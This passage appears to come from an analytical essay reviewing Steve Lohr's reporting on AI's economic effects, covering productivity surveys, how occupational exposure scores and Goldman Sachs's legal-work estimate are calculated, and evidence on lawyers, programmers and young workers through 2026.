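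Companies that invested in AI to develop products or reach customers also reported higher implied productivity, while those that wanted to cut labor costs showed no reliable gain. Lohr's article has less about products and customers, and most of its examples, such as the repair technicians at Johnson Controls, are about saving time. If Baslandze and colleagues are right, minutes saved per task are a poor guide to what a company will earn from AI, at least at first.

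### Whether the low point came in 2026

Gartner's "hype cycle" is a chart on which expectations for a new technology rise too high, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and recover as people learn to use it. Lovelock told Lohr to expect the low point for AI in 2026. In January, Gartner (2026) placed AI in the trough for the whole year. But in August the firm's research chief, Chris Howard, said generative AI was among the technologies then entering the trough, according to FutureCIO's *Simplifying amidst growing AI complexity*. If Howard is right, the bottom may come after 2026. Sales and profit figures can't show when it comes, because the chart tracks expectations.

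Companies were still disappointed, but they did not pull back. Gartner forecast in January that worldwide spending on all AI would grow by 44 percent in 2026, to $2.52 trillion. By October, Gartner (2026) described investment as strong and results as uneven, with companies worrying less about what the models could do and more about reliability and return. It also expected companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. S&P's newer survey had similar findings. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) describe growing use, many projects stuck in limited deployment and difficulty measuring the return, although owners considered most of the projects worthwhile.

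The strongest evidence that the payoff had stalled is in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Only 37 percent credited AI with any contribution to their organization's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, even though the share expanding AI across the organization had risen from 38 to 44 percent. Just 6 percent credited it with at least 5 percent of profit and called its value significant. The 37 percent can't be compared directly with the fewer than 20 percent who saw an effect in 2024, because the older question was about a tangible effect from generative AI, while the newer one covers any effect from any AI.

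Individual employees were much more positive, with 80 percent of respondents saying AI had made them more productive. Costs may explain part of the difference, since one in five said operating costs were limiting their organization's use of AI. How companies organize work may explain more, since nearly three-quarters of the most successful group had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. That fits Lohr's view of how companies benefit from new technologies, though McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells advice on such changes.

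Ma cites a bleaker result from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which about 90 percent of executives believed AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. This could be consistent with the implied gain of 0.6 percent, because the gains so far may be concentrated in a minority of companies. If nine companies in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 6 percent, the average would be 0.6 percent.

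### Productivity in the whole economy

National statistics do not yet show a productivity boom. Output per hour has grown solidly in recent years, but its growth slowed in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026).

Output per hour can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity, a broader measure, is meant to exclude this effect by counting only the growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. Bove reports that by May 2026 it had barely grown since a surge after the pandemic. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco see a parallel with the mid-1990s, when output per hour also sped up several years before the full benefit of the internet appeared. They suggest the country may be in the early stages of a boom that "will only become clear in retrospect."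 The comparison is reasonable, but the same figures are also consistent with no boom.

The finance executives expected AI to add 1.8 percent to revenue per worker in 2026, but national output per hour could rise by less even if the surveyed companies met that forecast. A company that uses AI to win customers from a competitor raises its own revenue per worker while the competitor's falls.

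## Which jobs are exposed, and how the estimates are made

If AI raises output per worker, a company can sell more or employ fewer people. When Lohr wrote about particular occupations in 2023 and 2024, it was too early to observe which would happen, so he cited estimates of exposure, which is how far the abilities or tasks a job requires overlap with what AI can do. An exposed job could disappear through automation, in which AI does the work in place of a person, or gain from augmentation, in which AI helps the person do it.

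### How a job gets its score

Lohr's April 2023 article on lawyers directly cites an exposure score, and his February 2024 article on banking and technology covers a report that builds on the same score. The score comes from Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, which started from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation requires. For each of more than 800 occupations, O*NET rates the prevalence and importance of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness.

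The researchers combined these ratings with a crowdsourced survey of how closely each ability is related to ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modeling. In their original score, an ability's exposure was the sum of its ten ratings. After ChatGPT appeared, they gave every application except language modeling a weight of zero. A job's score is then a weighted average over its abilities:

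job exposure = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

Here A is an ability's exposure, L is its prevalence in the job, I is its importance, and Σ means adding up the results for all 52 abilities.

Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 0.9 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 0.1. In an office job, comprehension might have a prevalence of 5 and an importance of 4, for a weight of 20, and steadiness might have a prevalence of 5 and an importance of 1, for a weight of 5. The job's score would be (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5) ÷ 25, or 0.74. A manual job with the two weights reversed would score 0.26. The scores are useful for ranking jobs, but a score of 0.74 does not mean that AI can do 74 percent of the work.

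The formula doesn't measure how well AI performs. Language modeling counts the same whether the model is the ChatGPT of 2022 or one that can solve a Millennium Prize problem, so the ranking would stay the same unless somebody repeated the survey. Dropping the other nine applications hardly changed the ranking, since the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.979.

Telemarketers came first in the new ranking, followed mostly by college teachers, and legal services was the most exposed industry. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher. Felten and colleagues use telemarketers to explain why they chose the neutral word "exposure." The score is the same whether software suggests replies to a telemarketer during a call or makes the call itself.

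### From jobs to companies and payrolls

In February 2024, Lohr covered *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Workforce*, a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and SHRM, an association of human resources managers. The two organizations applied the scores of Felten and colleagues to data on who worked at each company in 2021 and 2022. They weighted each occupation by its share of the company's total wages, because a company saves more by eliminating a highly paid job and gains more by making it more productive. A bank with many highly paid analysts therefore scores higher than one with the same number of low-paid analysts.

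Of the 36 large companies in the published table, Morgan Stanley has the highest score, 3.913, and Walmart the lowest, 3.399. According to the method, zero is average and each point is one standard deviation, a common measure of distance from the average. On that scale, even Walmart, a retailer with many shop workers, would be more than three standard deviations above average. The published scores must be on some other scale, which the report does not explain, so only the order of the companies means much.

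For the Times, the institute calculated a measure that is easier to understand: the share of a company's payroll that goes to jobs generative AI is likely to affect. The share was 60 to 80 percent or more at banks and some technology companies, and under 20 percent at Walmart, McDonald's and Delta Air Lines. Burning Glass Institute's *NYT*, a short summary of Lohr's article, gives the same ranges for whole industries. Unlike a score, a payroll share requires a cutoff for how exposed a job must be to count.

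If 70 percent of a bank's payroll goes to exposed jobs and AI saves the people in them 10 percent of their time, the bank saves time worth 7 percent of its payroll (0.70 × 0.10), not 70 percent. On a payroll of $1 billion, that time is worth $70 million.

According to the institute's summary, Lohr wrote that in the short term AI would mostly change what people do rather than eliminate their jobs, and that companies and governments should spend more on training. This matches part of the report, which expects augmentation in many occupations, but the report is gloomier than the article. It doesn't estimate total job losses, but it warns that workforce reductions "could become widespread over the coming decade" and tells executives that AI will "necessitate layoffs." *White-Collar Workers to Be Most Impacted by GenAI* (Maurer, 2024), SHRM's own news item, also put layoffs and slower hiring near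 the top.

In the report, companies lay off workers because productivity grows faster than demand for what the workers make. If output per worker rises by 10 percent and sales by 4 percent, for example, a company needs about 5.5 percent fewer people (1.04 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.945). According to the report, lower costs later lead to lower prices, demand recovers, and companies hire again, "at least somewhat." The cycle might take a decade or more.

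The report also gives a counterexample. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work from the 1970s, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Demand for branches grew enough that the number of tellers did not fall until 2011. An exposure score doesn't measure demand, so it can't show whether an occupation will turn out like the tellers or like the 5.5 percent.

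### Lawyers and the 44 percent

In 2011 the Times published an article headlined "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software," but employment in the legal profession then grew faster than in the workforce as a whole. In *A.I. Is Coming for Lawyers, Again*, Lohr expected generative AI to arrive gradually too, as "a steadily rising tide." He expected some jobs to disappear, but he also expected lawyers and paralegals to become more productive and new roles to appear.

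His examples show large time savings on narrow tasks. *Does AI threaten lawyers?*, the Oman Observer's reprint of the article, describes how Valdemar Washington, a lawyer in Flint, Michigan, loaded more than 400 pages from a lawsuit into a legal assistant called CoCounsel. In a few minutes, it summarized them and pointed him to a gap in the defense's case, work that would have taken him several hours. Another lawyer told Lohr that the software still struggled with open-ended questions, such as which witnesses were most credible. Firms also had a reason to adopt it slowly, because most bill by the hour and faster work means fewer hours to bill.

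Michael Wolf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics told Lohr that technology does cause large changes in employment, but that they usually take a decade or more. Office and administrative occupations had lost 1.3 million jobs since 1990. The bureau expected jobs for lawyers and paralegals to keep growing faster than average.

Lohr contrasted this with an estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. The estimate comes from a March 2023 Goldman Sachs report by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, who also used O*NET, but with its list of work activities rather than abilities. They judged that AI could take on 13 of 39 activities, including getting information, analyzing data and scheduling. O*NET rates how demanding each activity is on a scale from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage tasks up to level 4. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, for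 example, while ruling in court on a complicated motion is level 6.

They then averaged the activities of each occupation, giving more weight to the important and complex ones, to estimate how much of its workload AI could replace. They combined the occupations into groups, weighting each by how many people work in it. O*NET's "legal" group includes judges, law clerks, paralegals and people who search property titles, but legal secretaries belong to office support. The 44 percent is the estimated share of this group's workload that AI could replace, though some newspapers reported it as 44 percent of legal jobs. Lohr's "legal work" is closer, but a reader could take it to mean everything a law firm does.

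One critic in the legal trade checked the O*NET ratings and found that the result depends heavily on what "up to level 4" means. For lawyers, only three of the 13 activities have a rating of 4.0 or less, or 7.7 percent of all 39. If the phrase means anything below 5.0, the number rises to seven, or 17.9 percent. Three of the four extra activities have ratings between 4.09 and 4.26, and these are averages from a survey of 31 lawyers, so a few different answers could have moved them to 4.0 or below.

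The critic's percentages have a serious weakness of their own, because they count every activity equally. O*NET's 39 activities cover all kinds of work, and many matter little to a lawyer. If each of the seven exposed activities were four times as important as each of the other 32, their weighted share would be 28 ÷ 60, or 47 percent. The count therefore can't disprove Goldman's figure, but outsiders can't confirm that figure because Goldman did not publish the exact formula for its weights.

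Goldman's economists distinguished tasks from jobs. For illustration, they assumed that AI would replace a job if it could do at least half of the work, and assist with it if the share was between 10 and 49 percent. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7 percent of American jobs, assist with 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. But they predicted "replacement in legal and administrative fields" in the heading of their chart of the results by occupation, so they were less reassuring about lawyers' jobs than Lohr was.

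In August 2025, Artificial Lawyer's *Updated, Around 17% of Legal Jobs At AI Risk* gave a lower number, which the trade site derived from a newer Goldman chart after correcting a first attempt. The site read the chart as putting about 228,000 legal jobs at risk and divided that by the country's 1.3 million lawyers. If the chart also counts paralegals and other legal staff, as Goldman's earlier one did, the true share is smaller. The 17 percent is also a share of jobs, so the drop from 44 percent doesn't show that Goldman had become less worried. Goldman Sachs has since estimated that wide adoption of AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers, and it lists legal and administrative assistants, not lawyers, among those at higher risk.

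Later evidence supports Lohr on both the usefulness of the software and the slow pace of change. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites an experiment in which an AI tool sped up young lawyers' work on tasks such as drafting contracts. But faster drafting doesn't necessarily make a lawsuit cheaper, as Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Why AI Won’t Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)*. If both sides can write more motions and search more cases, each has to do more to win, and clients pay for the extra work. Rules against practicing law without a license also make it risky for a software company to advise clients directly, and somebody still has to supervise what the AI produces.

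In most of the United States, only lawyers may own law firms, which can leave small firms badly run. Curl, a law student who worked on the research behind the discussion, said that lawyers in many small practices bill only about 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day and spend the rest on administration and finding clients. If AI halved the time spent on billable work and changed nothing else, it would free about 1.2 hours, or 14 percent of the day. Rozenshtein, a law professor, replied that AI agents can also take over invoicing and finding clients, which would save much more time.

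These obstacles are more likely to protect lawyers' jobs than to lower their clients' bills. An arms race in litigation keeps lawyers busy because AI's speed doesn't reduce the amount of work a case requires. The arms race offers less protection to a paralegal whose main task is the document review that Washington's software did in minutes.

### Coders after 2025

Goldman's 2023 exposure estimate for computer and mathematical occupations was 29 percent, far below its estimate for law. By 2026, however, AI had changed programming much more than law. Arvind Narayanan, who took part in the discussion with Rozenshtein and colleagues, points out that both fields consist of purely mental work but that software engineering has no licensing rules to slow adoption. Code is also easier to check than a legal brief. Exposure scores leave out both differences.

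In February 2025, Lohr reported in *A.I. Is Prompting an Evolution, Not an Extinction, for Coders* that software developers were already using AI widely. Nearly two-thirds had AI coding tools, according to one survey. Studies in real businesses found daily productivity gains of 10 to 30 percent. Developers at the accounting firm KPMG reported saving an average of 4.5 hours a week, which is about 11 percent of a 40-hour week and near the bottom of that range.

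The title summarizes the view of most people Lohr interviewed. They expected better tools to increase demand for software, as earlier tools had, and they expected developers to spend more time on design, troubleshooting and users' needs. Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at IDC, said AI would not eliminate the need for developers' skills, "not anytime soon anyway." David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, expected deep changes that would reach developers sooner than other occupations. Thomas Dohmke, who ran the code-hosting company GitHub, predicted that AI would "before long" write 80 to 90 percent of corporate developers' code.

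At Anthropic, that happened within 20 months. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the registration filing for Anthropic's stock offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that the company still employed about 5,300 people at the end of that month.

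The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how many programmers a company needs. Ten programmers might together write 1,000 lines a day without AI. If they keep writing 1,000 lines and AI adds 9,000, AI's share is 90 percent and nobody has lost any work. If the company still wants only 1,000 lines and AI writes 900 of them, AI's share is also 90 percent, but the programmers write a tenth of what they used to. Whether they keep their jobs then depends on how much of their time they had spent typing code.

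Anthropic seems closer to the first case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company was producing more code per person. By August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in nontechnical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Hiring managers emphasized judgment and autonomy more and technical expertise less, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and a company growing that fast can use much more code, so few others can expect the same results.

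The national figures also suggest that programming jobs are changing more than disappearing. SIEPR reports that over the past year job postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations. Employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing in 2026, though more slowly than before. In *A.I. Isn't Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet* (Metz, 2026), Grady Booch, a former chief scientist at IBM Research, predicts that skilled programmers will have more work as companies build more ambitious software.

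Across all occupations, the exposure score has so far been a poor predictor of unemployment. SIEPR sorted workers into five groups using Felten and colleagues' original score. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

Young workers are the exception, and Lohr's article showed signs of this. Demand for junior engineers was already weak in early 2025. John Giorgi, a computer scientist at Abridge, gave his AI assistant tasks he might otherwise have given an intern, and said he would be worried if he were just entering the field. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen later found the pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed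 ones, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it. In data through June 2026, the gap was 19 percent.

That 19 percent is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job. If employment of young people in less exposed jobs had grown by 5 percent, their employment in exposed jobs would have fallen by about 15 percent. AI may not have caused the whole gap, either. Hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such influences, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of that later decline, because by then the models were better and more companies used them.

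Companies can shrink their junior ranks without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a study based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Burning Glass Institute and SHRM had recommended hiring freezes instead of layoffs, and warned that the workforce would grow older as a result. So far that warning has been more accurate than their forecast of widespread layoffs.
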